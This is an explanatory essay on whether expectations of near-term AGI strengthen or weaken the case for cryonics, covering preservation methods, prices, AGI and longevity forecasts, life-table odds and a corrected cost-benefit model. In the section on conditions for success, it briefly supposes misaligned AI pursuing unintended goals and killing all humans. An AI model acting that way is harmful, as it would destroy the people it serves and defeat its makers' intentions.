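# How Expectations About Near-Term AGI Change the Case for Cryonics

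## What is cryonics, and why does the arrival of AGI matter to it?

Cryonics means preserving a person's body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. The idea dates from the 1960s. According to Fortune (2024), around 500 people worldwide have been preserved so far. A handful of organisations in the United States, Europe and Australia offer the service. Brain preservation is a wider term for any method, using cold or chemicals, that aims to keep the structure of a brain intact for possible revival.

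Nobody has ever revived a preserved human. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, no complex living organism has been revived after the full procedure, and nobody knows how to do it. People who sign up for cryonics are betting on technology that does not exist, and the wait could run to centuries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, might cut that wait to years. It might also cure aging before someone who has signed up dies, or it might wipe out everyone, including people already preserved.

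### What happens in a preservation

The Cryonics Society, which promotes the practice, explains that providers can begin only after legal death. In a hospital or hospice, that usually means when the heart stops and the doctors do not try to restart it. Brain cells stay alive for at least some minutes after that, so speed matters a great deal.

Alcor, a nonprofit in Scottsdale, Arizona, describes a good case as one in which the member is dying in a nearby hospice and a team waits around the clock, which is called standby. Once an independent nurse or physician has pronounced death, the team puts the patient in ice water and uses a machine to compress the chest, restoring blood flow so that oxygen reaches the brain while it cools. The team isn't trying to wake the patient, and one of the drugs it gives is an anesthetic, which lowers the brain's demand for oxygen. Other drugs prevent blood clots,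 which would later keep the protective chemicals out.

Those chemicals are there to prevent ice, which wrecks cells. At Alcor's facility, a surgeon connects the major blood vessels to a pump, which washes out the remaining blood and replaces it with cryoprotectant, a kind of medical antifreeze. The concentration rises slowly to half its final strength over two hours, which limits the osmotic stress on the cells. It then rises quickly to full strength, about 60%, and stays there for about an hour, until the fluid leaving the veins reaches the same concentration. The team watches the brain through two small holes in the skull. A healthy brain shrinks slightly from the bone, while one that went a long time without circulation swells.

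Cold nitrogen gas then cools the body below −124°C in about three hours. At that temperature, tissue that has absorbed enough cryoprotectant vitrifies, meaning it turns glassy with little or no ice. Over the next two weeks, Alcor lowers the temperature to −196°C and moves the patient into a vacuum-insulated tank of liquid nitrogen, which staff top up every few weeks. Alcor says the brain can vitrify completely under ideal conditions, while other tissues end up as a mixture of glass and ice. Large organs also crack as they cool to −196°C, and no provider has solved this problem.

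Many cases are far from ideal. After a sudden death, or a death abroad, the body may stay warm for hours. Blood vessels clog, brain cells begin to break down, and cryoprotectant can no longer enter the tissue. The provider can then only pack the body in dry ice without cryoprotectant, a "straight freeze", which Alcor calls devastating to cell structures.

Another method, aldehyde fixation, doesn't require deep cold. Technicians pump chemicals such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels, which lock the brain's proteins in place. According to *Services*, by the Oregon nonprofit Sparks Brain Preservation, its staff fix the brain, remove it with part of the spinal cord, and store it in preservative fluid at refrigerator temperature. Sparks thinks the result may be good enough when the procedure is done up to 24 or 48 hours after death, but admits that nobody has established the real limit.

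Fixation rules out revival by simple rewarming because the chemicals bind proteins to one another. *Cryonics*, Alcor's magazine, objected in 2013 that current medicine cannot undo this, so the method in a sense kills the brain in order to preserve it. Sparks still considers its method superior to traditional cryonics, a view that *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, a September 2025 comparison of five providers, calls highly controversial in the field. Much of the disagreement is about which kind of revival to expect.

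### How might revival work?

A declaration of death is a judgement about what medicine can do now. *The biostasis concept of death*, published by the Berlin cryonics provider Tomorrow.bio, distinguishes legal death from information-theoretic death, which is damage so great that no technology could recover the structure that encoded the person. The case for cryonics is that someone can be legally dead for a long time without being dead in the stricter sense.

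Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defended cryonics in *You Only Live Twice* (2008) by comparing a person to a hard drive. Overwriting a drive with zeros may leave traces that a specialist can read, while burning it leaves nothing. He argued that filling a person with cryoprotectant and cooling them is not a reliable way to erase them. One reader replied that nobody can in practice recover an overwritten drive, and that nobody knows whether the fine structure that survives preservation is the structure that matters. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the information is gone. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that it is, but no evidence that it survives. Alcor concedes that nobody knows how much memory and personality would survive hours of cardiac arrest.

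LessWrong's *Cryonics*, an entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, names the two proposed ways to bring a person back if the information survives.

One is physical repair. Doctors would rewarm the body or brain and repair the cracks, the ice damage and the toxic effects of the cryoprotectant, along with whatever the patient died of and presumably old age. Rewarming is itself difficult, because glassy tissue can form ice if it warms too slowly. Emil Kendziorra, the founder of Tomorrow.bio, told Tech.eu's *Not just science fiction* (2025) that revival requires rapid rewarming, among other things. Tomorrow.bio's *The Cryopreservation Guide* names nanotechnology, molecular repair and regenerative medicine as possible means of repair, and describes the remaining barriers as mainly technical. Tomorrow.bio sells cryopreservation, and those technical barriers include building machines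 that can repair a brain molecule by molecule.

The other route is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. The original tissue does not have to live again, so a chemically fixed brain would work as well as a vitrified one if its structure is intact. Many people doubt that the model would be the same person rather than a copy. Yudkowsky pointed out that scanning a brain does not commit anyone to emulation, since a future technology that could read all the information in a brain might use it to rebuild the brain physically.

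### How people pay

The vast majority of Alcor members pay through life insurance. The member takes out a policy that pays the provider at death and covers the procedure and storage. Prepayment is the main alternative, and often the only option for people insurers turn down. Sparks also accepts money from a will or a trust.

Sparks lists a price of $45,000 for preserving a brain. Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* listed $200,000 for a whole body in 2022, and *The Total Cost of Biostasis* put that price at $220,000 by September 2025. Preserving only the head cost $80,000 at Alcor in 2022. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 for a whole body, but this excludes standby and transport. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* estimates the total with both at about $106,000 for a member living in the United States.

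Membership dues are extra. Alcor charges adults $15 a year for each year of their age, so a 45-year-old pays $675 a year. Tomorrow.bio charges €50 a month. Sparks charges nothing to sign up and gives a 20% discount to people who have paid for membership for two years.

Paying for cryonics through insurance can keep the monthly cost low even when the total price is high. For young, healthy members of Tomorrow.bio, premiums start at about $7 a month for preserving the brain or $30 for the whole body. These premiums are for term insurance, which expires after a set number of years and pays nothing if the member outlives it.

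### What AGI has to do with it

Almost all the obstacles to reviving a preserved person are unsolved research problems, and the same is true of curing aging. Research is intellectual work, so an AGI could do it, with many copies working at once. It could also do AI research, which many people expect to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. If that happens, medical problems that seemed likely to take centuries might be solved in years.

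A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. For example, someone might think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within five years and a 70% chance within twenty-five, with the remaining 30% for later or never. Having short timelines means putting a lot of the probability on the early years.

The key medical milestone for cryonics is longevity escape velocity (LEV), the point from which medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year. A woman who can expect to live another 20 years would ordinarily have about 19 left a year later. Past LEV, she would have more than 20, and more again the year after. As long as she got the treatments, she would no longer die of aging, though she could still die in an accident such as a car crash.

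A cryonics arrangement succeeds only if all of the following happen, and an earlier AGI makes some of them more likely and others less likely.

1. **The person dies before LEV.** An earlier AGI makes this less likely, if it brings cures with it. Missing this condition is good news for the member, who has spent some money on premiums and dues and is still alive.
2. **The provider preserves them well.** This depends mostly on how and where they die, and the date of AGI changes it little. AI may improve the methods: Kendziorra told Tech.eu that Tomorrow.bio was looking into AI for finding new cryoprotectants, something the field had struggled with for decades. But people who die before better methods exist get the methods of their day.
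3. **Humanity survives.** The worry here is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Extinction risk, often called p(doom), is the probability that AI kills all humans. People who take it seriously mostly think that an earlier AGI makes survival less likely, because researchers have less time to learn how to make such systems safe.
4. **Storage lasts.** An earlier AGI makes this likelier, simply because the wait is shorter. A tank that needs liquid nitrogen every three weeks needs some 500 refills in thirty years and more than 5,000 in three centuries, and somebody has to be there to pay for each one. Of Alcor's $200,000, $115,000 goes into a trust for long-term care.
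5. **Someone can revive them, and does.** An earlier AGI should bring the ability sooner, though estimates that revival will ever work differ widely. Willingness is a separate matter. It depends on who or what controls the technology and whether they care about people in tanks, and an early date settles neither. It may help a little that someone preserved recently is likelier to have living friends and relatives who want them back.

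The chance that the arrangement works is the product of the five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. Because early AGI raises some of them and lowers others, people who expect AGI at the same time can disagree about whether to sign up. They tend to rely on one of three arguments.

One argument is that AGI will make cryonics unnecessary. If AGI arrives soon and goes well, it will cure aging and most diseases within the lifetime of nearly everyone who is now young or middle-aged. They will never need to be preserved, so the money they spent on insurance premiums and membership dues will have been wasted.

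A more pessimistic argument is that cryonics is worthless because, if AGI arrives soon and goes badly, it will kill the preserved along with the living. A contract with a cryonics provider would not protect anyone from that. On this view, the money would do more good if spent on the years that remain or on lowering the risk from AGI.

The opposing argument is that cryonics becomes more valuable as insurance. Even if cures are close, a person can die next year of an accident or an undiagnosed cancer. If AGI arrives soon afterwards and goes well, revival would become possible after a short time in storage, so preservation would save someone who had missed the cures by a few years.

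## How likely is a person to die before AI can cure aging?

The argument that AGI will make cryonics unnecessary has four premises.

1. AGI will arrive soon.
2. It will quickly produce treatments that stop aging.
3. Those treatments will reach the person who is considering cryonics.
4. That person will still be alive when they do.

The four premises can fail separately, so someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Estimates of when AGI will arrive, how long it will need to produce treatments and how long those treatments will take to spread can be combined into a date when they would be widely available. A life table then gives a person's odds of living until that date.

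### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives some of the slower forecasts. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), using a demanding definition of AGI. A system on the market has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Respondents gave the year in which they expected most of the panel to agree that such a system exists.

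The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' estimate of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Accounting for that gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because each input is a median across different people's answers.

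The panel may well be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel argues that AI will soon take over AI research, and that many years of progress will then happen in one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on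 well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

Patel's other evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that such systems prove theorems but have shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs that ability, because a lab can try many ideas and measure which ones improve training.

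Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the process would go so far. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that there was around a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of such AI before 2029 above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. They mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, while Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give that idea much credence.

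The November forecasts have the advantage of accounting for the autumn's results in mathematics, which the panel could not consider. But Patel's date moved by several years in about three months, so it could move again.

### From AGI to a cure for aging

Longevity escape velocity (LEV) could come long after AGI, because it takes years to learn whether a drug slows aging, while a lab can often learn quickly whether a new training method works. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may therefore still have to wait decades for LEV.

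In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that curing most diseases within five to ten years was possible if researchers could apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development (Jiemian News, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*, 2026). He hedged much less in a November video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

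In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. One of his reasons is that a tiny number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make most of the great discoveries. This suggests that biology is short of skill, which AI could supply in large amounts. He was very sceptical, however, that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. He thought a doubling of the human lifespan was possible, but wrote that nobody can guarantee that escape velocity is biologically achievable.

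Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made similar claims. According to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, he has argued that AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks, and has talked of an "end of disease" within the next ten years. His main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but doesn't tell them whether blocking that protein will make a patient better. Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, raised $5 billion in November 2026, when it was still moving its first programmes towards clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

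Most of the objections are about what happens after a drug is discovered. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects many of them. Dave Ricks, CEO of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent" and that progress would likely be steady and incremental. Rod Wong, a doctor who expects AI to shorten drug development greatly, listed steps that developers aren't allowed to skip, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and dealings with the US drug regulator. Nicolas Kirchuk, who heads a cancer-drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s.

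Kirchuk does think AI could turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, as HIV is now. That would be a failure by the standard of Amodei's video, but it would help someone trying to stay alive until LEV nearly as much as a cure.

Others rejected the ten-year date. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is very optimistic about AI in medicine, and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, both called it impossible. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the projections "complete BS". Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms tasked with analysing 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a viable drug. This is good evidence against those firms' sales pitches, but weaker evidence about AGI, which would be much more capable. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, that Amodei himself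 admitted this failure to deliver is the fairest criticism of the industry.

Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a chosen molecule, which it announced in early 2021. Laboratory work and the earlier human trials took the next five years. In September 2026 the company announced, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, that it had begun a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators normally want before they approve a medicine. According to the announcement, the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. That would mean approval in 2029 or 2030, about nine years after Insilico chose the molecule. Even if AI had found the molecule almost immediately, patients would get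 the drug only about a year and a half sooner.

The process need not always take nine years. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients and a long time. Amodei argues in the 2024 essay that AI would find drugs with much larger effects, which trials can confirm faster. Institutions can also move faster when they want to. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, and manufacturers started production before the trial results came in.

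Aging is a harder case than a virus, though. In *Cryonics as Plan A*, More points out that it is hard to tell whether a treatment extends the maximum human lifespan until many years have passed. Researchers could measure something quicker, such as a blood test that tracks biological age, but somebody would first have to show that people who improve on the test live longer. AGI as the forecasting panel defined it would not shorten this wait by itself. The definition covers only non-physical work, and greater intelligence does not change the two to three years a mouse takes to grow old.

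Curing diseases would also fall short of curing aging. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so even treatments that halved the risk at every age would give people only about eight more years. After that, their risk would be back where it started and still rising. LEV requires new treatments to keep arriving in time for the people kept alive by earlier ones. None of these treatments has to cure aging completely, as long as each keeps people alive until the next one arrives.

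Then the treatments have to reach the person. Factories must make them in quantity, a regulator must allow them in a country where the person can get them, and someone must pay. A 90-year-old may be too frail for a therapy that works well at 60. But a rich patient willing to take an unproven drug might get it years before everyone else, and a dying patient has little to lose by trying.

Amodei's figure of five to ten years between AGI and LEV is optimistic. If AGI arrives on Patel's date of 2030, LEV would follow between 2035 and 2040, a wait of 9 to 14 years from 2026. The wait would be 19 to 24 years with Erdil's date of 2040, and 29 to 34 years with the expert panel's date of 2050. If trials and slow institutions stretch the gap to twenty years, LEV would not come until 2050 even on Patel's date for AGI.

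### The chance of dying first

A life table starts with a group of newborns and shows how many would still be alive at each age if the death rates of a given year never changed. The chance that someone dies within a certain number of years is

1 − (survivors at the later age ÷ survivors at the present age).

The survivor numbers in this section approximate the National Center for Health Statistics' 2023 US life table for men and women combined. Out of 1,000 newborns, about 978 reach 30, 970 reach 35, 947 reach 45, 875 reach 60, 828 reach 65, 685 reach 75, 575 reach 80, 425 reach 85, 250 reach 90 and 100 reach 95. Almost nobody reaches 110. Results based on these numbers could be off by a percentage point or two because of the approximation.

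| Age now | Dies within 5 years | Dies within 15 years | Dies within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (978 − 970) ÷ 978 = 0.8% | (978 − 947) ÷ 978 = 3% | (978 − 875) ÷ 978 = 11% |
| 60 | (875 − 828) ÷ 875 = 5% | (875 − 685) ÷ 875 = 22% | (875 − 250) ÷ 875 = 71% |
| 80 | (575 − 425) ÷ 575 = 26% | (575 − 100) ÷ 575 = 83% | nearly 100% |

The 15-year column roughly matches Patel's date for AGI plus Amodei's gap. Even on that optimistic schedule, more than a fifth of 60-year-olds and most 80-year-olds would die before LEV. The 30-year column is close to the expert panel's date plus the same gap. On that schedule, a 30-year-old has about a nine in ten chance of living to see LEV, while a 60-year-old would probably die first. The five-year column is for people who think even Patel's date is too late. If LEV arrived in 2031, about a quarter of today's 80-year-olds would die before then.

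These are averages over the whole population. Women have a lower risk of dying than men at every age, and a healthy non-smoker's risk is lower than the average for either sex. Someone with heart failure has a much higher risk. The table assumes death rates stay at 2023 levels, so it overstates the risk if medicine improves before LEV. It also excludes deaths caused by AI.

For young people, most of the chance of missing LEV comes from the possibility that it arrives too late for them or never, which the table leaves out. Suppose a 30-year-old thinks there is a 40% chance that LEV is 15 years away, a 30% chance that it is 30 years away, and a 30% chance that it will come too late or never. Their chance of dying first is 0.4 × 3% + 0.3 × 11% + 0.3 × 100%, or 34.5%, and 30 of those percentage points come from the last case. A young person who says they won't need cryonics is therefore betting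 mostly on when LEV arrives, and only a little on avoiding an early death. A small chance of dying soon also doesn't by itself make cryonics a bad buy, since life insurance is cheap for the same people.

### Why the cause of death matters

The table counts deaths and takes no account of how they happen, which matters a great deal for cryonics.

In the United States, accidents, a category that includes drug overdoses, kill more people in their twenties and thirties than any disease. Suicide and homicide are also common causes of death at these ages. People who die in these ways tend to be preserved badly. Hours may pass before anyone finds the body or calls the cryonics provider. The head may be injured. A coroner can order an autopsy, which delays cooling further and may involve removing and cutting the brain. Some accident victims die slowly in intensive care, which gives a standby team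 time to reach them. Still, a 30-year-old's chance of dying within 15 years and being preserved well is clearly lower than their 3% chance of dying in that time.

The mismatch is worst for procedures that depend on a planned death. Nectome, an American company that combines aldehyde fixation with cold storage, designs its service around medically assisted dying so that its staff can begin almost immediately after legal death. The US states that permit assisted dying limit it to adults with a terminal illness, normally with six months or less to live, which excludes a healthy person who dies in a road accident. Critics have said that this makes the service a poor fit for people with short AI timelines, who are mostly young and expect that any death before AGI would be sudden.

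Nectome accepts that most healthy young people don't die in a way that fits its procedure, but replies that they have parents and grandparents. The company has found that most customers want to buy a preservation for someone they love, and it lets them transfer one to another person. The life table supports this reply. If a 30-year-old's parents are both 60 and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one parent dies within 15 years is 1 − 0.78 × 0.78, or about 39%, which is more than ten times the 30-year-old's own risk. A family that considers only its youngest adult will conclude that it can wait for the cures, but an older member will probably die before they arrive.

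Older people are also more likely to die with warning. Many cancers and some organ failures give patients weeks or months to move near a provider and arrange a standby. Population averages don't apply to someone with a terminal diagnosis. A patient with a year to live is very unlikely to be saved by AGI, even on Kokotajlo's timeline, so the argument that cryonics is unnecessary has almost no force for them.

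However, a foreseeable death isn't always good for preservation. Dementia destroys brain tissue for years before it kills, and cryonics can't preserve structure that is already gone. A stroke can destroy brain tissue in minutes. More advises people with cryonics arrangements to keep their blood vessels healthy above all, because strokes, aneurysms and sudden cardiac arrests either damage the brain directly or delay the start of the procedure.

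### Cryonics as "plan B"

Many people who sign up for cryonics think of it as a backup. They plan to stay alive until medicine controls aging, and expect to need cryonics only if they are unlucky. More, who used to run Alcor, disagreed in a 2022 essay in Alcor's magazine, arguing that nearly everyone alive will need cryonics and that it should be the main plan.

The case rests largely on a long record of failed predictions. A group of scientists polled in 1964 expected chemical control of aging by the early 21st century. Two polls in 1969 produced dates between 1993 and 2017. In 1978 the writer Robert Anton Wilson told readers that people might live long enough for each breakthrough to carry them to the next, an idea now called LEV. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a 2019 in which expected lifespan exceeded 100 years. But US life expectancy at birth was 78.7 years in both 2010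 and 2018.

More adds that LEV might arrive too late for a particular person, even one who is right to expect it. Suppose a man of 58 expects medicine to be adding a full year of life per year by the time he is 80. If progress accelerates more slowly than he expected, and medicine is then adding only three months a year, he may live just a few years longer than he would have anyway and die before LEV arrives.

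More's essay doesn't consider AGI, which is its main weakness as an argument in 2026. The failed forecasts it cites were about what human scientists would achieve, and machines that do the research could break the pattern. Still, the earlier optimists also thought they had new evidence. Wilson wrote that expert opinion grew more hopeful with every survey because laboratory results improved every year. But results can improve every year without anyone knowing how far away the goal is, and that is roughly the situation with AI and aging now. The past failures are a good reason to add years to any predicted date for LEV, especially one from someone with something to sell. The same caution applies to More, who ends by urging readers to join Alcor.

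People who count on LEV and turn out to be wrong will also find it hard to sign up for cryonics late. More gives three examples of people who put off signing up. Jeremy develops an autoimmune disease and finds that no insurer will sell him the policy he needs to pay for cryonics. Joan waits until she is 74, when she can no longer afford the premiums and has too little saved to prepay. Carl has a fatal heart attack a few months after looking at a provider's website.

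More expects cryonics to remain useful even after LEV, because people would still die from accidents, murders, wars and new pathogens that their improved immune systems couldn't handle.

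## If cures may be near, is cryonics still worth paying for?

Life insurance is cheap for people who are unlikely to die soon, but other costs of cryonics don't depend on the risk of death. For young people who expect cures soon, those costs matter most.

### Progress that comes soon, but not too soon

In 2014 a cryonics member who paid about $50 a month for life insurance offered $500 to anyone with a convincing reason to cancel. One person replied that people should ask how likely they are to both need cryonics and have it work, instead of just how likely it is to work.

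If revival takes many centuries, wars, accidents or bankruptcies will probably destroy the preserved bodies first. Most of the chance of success therefore comes from futures where technology advances enormously within a century or so. But in many of those futures, it advances so fast that someone who is young today gets the cures without ever dying, and so never needs cryonics.

Another participant in the debate quantified this. Suppose someone is 90% sure of being alive in 40 years, and expects cures for aging and the ability to revive people to arrive at about the same time. If both arrive within those 40 years, this person has at most a 10% chance of needing preservation first, compared with 100% if they arrive shortly after the person would have died anyway. The expected benefit of preservation is therefore about ten times smaller if they arrive within the 40 years.

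A defender of cryonics compared it to fire insurance. A policy covers this year's fires at a price that reflects this year's risk, so nobody cancels it because houses might be fireproof by 2075. The owner can drop it once fires stop being a danger. Life insurance and cryonics membership work in much the same way. The person in the example would pay for 40 years of cover at a 10% risk of death, then cancel when the cures arrived. The benefit is ten times smaller, but the cost is also roughly ten times smaller. The participant who built the example accepted this but said some effect would remain because members pay part of the cost early.

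The reply seems right about cures that come soon enough to make cryonics unnecessary, but it doesn't help if revival comes too late. An insurer charges for the risk that a member will die, and the premium is the same even if the cryonics provider goes bankrupt in 2150, before the member can be revived. Low premiums therefore don't justify cryonics for someone who thinks it will almost certainly fail.

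Low premiums can also mislead people who like cryonics. A premium of $30 a month is low because the member probably won't die during the term, so it should be compared with the value of being revived multiplied by the chance of dying in that term. Insurance makes cryonics much cheaper only for people who stop needing it. Without LEV, everyone dies eventually, so a member can expect to pay something close to the full price of preservation over a lifetime.

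### A published cost-benefit model

*Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, includes a short program that estimates the value of signing up at each age. The program multiplies the chance of preservation, the chance of revival, the years gained, the value of a year, the chance of dying before longevity escape velocity (LEV) and a score for preservation quality, then subtracts the cost.

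niplav puts the chance of revival at 5%. Published estimates ranged from a small fraction of 1% to more than 85%, and a selection of them averaged about 13%. niplav took 10% as reasonable for a young or middle-aged person, then halved it because many of the people making the estimates were sympathetic to cryonics. The 90% chance that a member gets preserved at all is a guess, because Alcor had not answered a request for the real figure.

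niplav assumes a revived person gains 4,260 years, the average of three estimates (roughly 1,000, 2,850 and 8,938 years) of how long people would live if they died only from causes other than aging. niplav values each year at $50,000, a common threshold for deciding whether a health plan should cover a treatment, and doesn't discount for time, so a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year.

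The quality score depends on how people die. Relative to an ideal case, niplav scored heart disease at 85%, cancer at 60%, accidents at 55%, stroke at 30% and Alzheimer's disease at 20%, but admitted to knowing very little about medicine. The average is about 65% regardless of age at sign-up, because most people die old.

The program takes its costs from Alcor's 2016 price list. Preserving only the head cost $80,000, plus a $10,000 surcharge for members outside the United States and Canada. Membership cost $525 a year for most adults, with discounts for students and long-standing members, and standby cost another $180 a year. The program also assumes that each year 5% of the people who intend to sign up lose interest, so only about 60% would still sign up after ten years.

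niplav's model assumes that longevity escape velocity (LEV) arrives in 2080, a date niplav called somewhat arbitrary. In the model, signing up immediately is worth about $848,000 to a 20-year-old and $3 million to a 40-year-old. The 40-year-old gains more because they will probably die before 2080, while the 20-year-old has a good chance of living until then.

Nearly all of this value comes from not discounting the distant future. The economist Robin Hanson, whom niplav quotes, also assumed a 5% chance of revival, and valued a year of life at $100,000 for someone earning $50,000. But he discounted the years after revival by 2% a year, then halved the result because a person might only half identify with whoever wakes up, which gave a present value of $125,000. Before adjusting for the quality of preservation, niplav's figures give a 5% chance of gaining $213 million, for an expected value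 of about $10.7 million.

niplav also ran a simulation for a 20-year-old that drew the uncertain inputs at random. The mean value of signing up was $18 million, but the median was a loss of about $100,000. A few runs with extremely long lives after revival pulled up the mean, while in many others LEV arrived first and the member had apparently paid for nothing. A negative median isn't a reason to refuse insurance, since most people who insure their homes against fire lose money too. But someone who cancelled a life insurance policy when LEV arrived would have lost only the premiums and dues, far less than $100,000.

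### What happens when the cures come sooner

In 2025 niplav ran the program again for a 30-year-old, with earlier dates for LEV. If LEV came in 2030, signing up wasn't worthwhile at any age. With LEV in 2040, it was worthwhile only if the person waited 11 to 15 years, and even then was worth less than $10,000. With LEV in 2050, signing up at once was worthwhile, but waiting 13 years gave the highest value, about $45,000.

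The three results depend on two mistakes, so they support the view that near-term cures make cryonics a waste of money less strongly than they seem to. The published code does reproduce all three if revival happens around 2100.

The more important mistake is that the code multiplies the benefit by the chance of dying before LEV but always subtracts the full $90,000 for preservation, even though a member who lives to see LEV never has the procedure. niplav even assumes in the text that insurers can account for the date of LEV when setting prices, which would make insurance very cheap if LEV were five years away.

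With LEV in 2080, this hardly affected the result for a 40-year-old, who would almost certainly die first and use the $90,000. With LEV in 2030 it decides the answer. On the program's mortality curve, a 30-year-old has about a 0.18% chance of dying within five years. The benefit before any discount for quality or extinction is

0.9 × 0.05 × 4,260 × $50,000 × 0.0018 ≈ $17,500.

At the same risk, the expected cost of the procedure is 0.0018 × $90,000, or about $165. The code charges 545 times as much.

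The other mistake is that the code adds the risk of extinction from AI to the chance of dying before LEV, as if extinction created more chances to use cryonics. It should lower the value of cryonics instead, because nobody would be left to carry out the preservation. The added risk starts at zero, so it makes no difference to someone who signs up today, but it makes waiting look better every year. A 30-year-old who waits until 45 and signs up in the year LEV arrives has no chance of dying before LEV, yet the code puts that chance at 3.5% and the chance of living to 45 at 102.5%. The advice to wait 11 to 15 years if LEV comes in 2040 depends entirely on this error.

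The table below shows corrected figures for a 30-year-old who signed up in 2025. The benefit includes the 65% quality score and a discount of about 48% for the risk that humanity goes extinct during the member's second life. Both cost columns include a $300 sign-up charge and annual dues. The last column also includes standby fees for every year of membership, while the original code always includes ten years of them.

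| LEV arrives | Chance of dying first | Benefit | Cost in the original code | Cost scaled to the risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.18% | $5,900 | $94,700 | $4,000 |
| 2040 | 1.0% | $33,400 | $100,000 | $11,800 |
| 2050 | 3.5% | $113,000 | $104,300 | $20,200 |

If LEV arrives in 2030, a loss of almost $89,000 becomes a gain of about $1,900. If it arrives in 2040, a loss of $66,600 becomes a gain of $21,600, and if it arrives in 2050, a gain of less than $9,000 rises to more than $90,000. With niplav's values, near-term cures make cryonics less valuable but still worth buying.

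The $1,900 gain is very fragile, though, and disappears if the chance of revival is below about 3.4%. LEV in 2030 is also an extreme case, since even Patel's AGI forecast combined with Amodei's estimate for curing diseases puts LEV in 2035 at the earliest.

Hanson's valuation gives a much worse result. If preservation at death is worth $125,000, a 1% chance of using it before 2040 is worth less than $1,300, while membership costs $11,800. Even if LEV arrives in 2050, the benefit is about $4,400 and the cost about $20,200. Correcting the charge for preservation does not help, because the dues alone exceed the benefit. The case for a young person signing up therefore depends on placing a very high value on a very long life after revival.

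niplav also tried a sceptic's inputs: a 1% chance of revival, a 60% chance of preservation and only 50 more years of life. Signing up lost money at every age. Scaling the price to the risk of death would make the loss smaller but couldn't remove it, because preservation at death would be worth only $15,000 and cost $90,000.

In the 2025 figures, niplav kept the chance of revival at 5%, but an AGI powerful enough to bring LEV forward by decades might also make revival more likely, which would strengthen the case for cryonics.

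### Deaths that the curve leaves out

The program's mortality curve is a pure Gompertz curve, in which the risk of dying rises exponentially with age. It fits old age fairly well. Actuaries often add a constant for accidents and other deaths that can happen at any age, but niplav didn't. The omission matters most for the young. The US life table gives a 30-year-old about a 0.8% chance of dying within five years, more than four times the program's figure.

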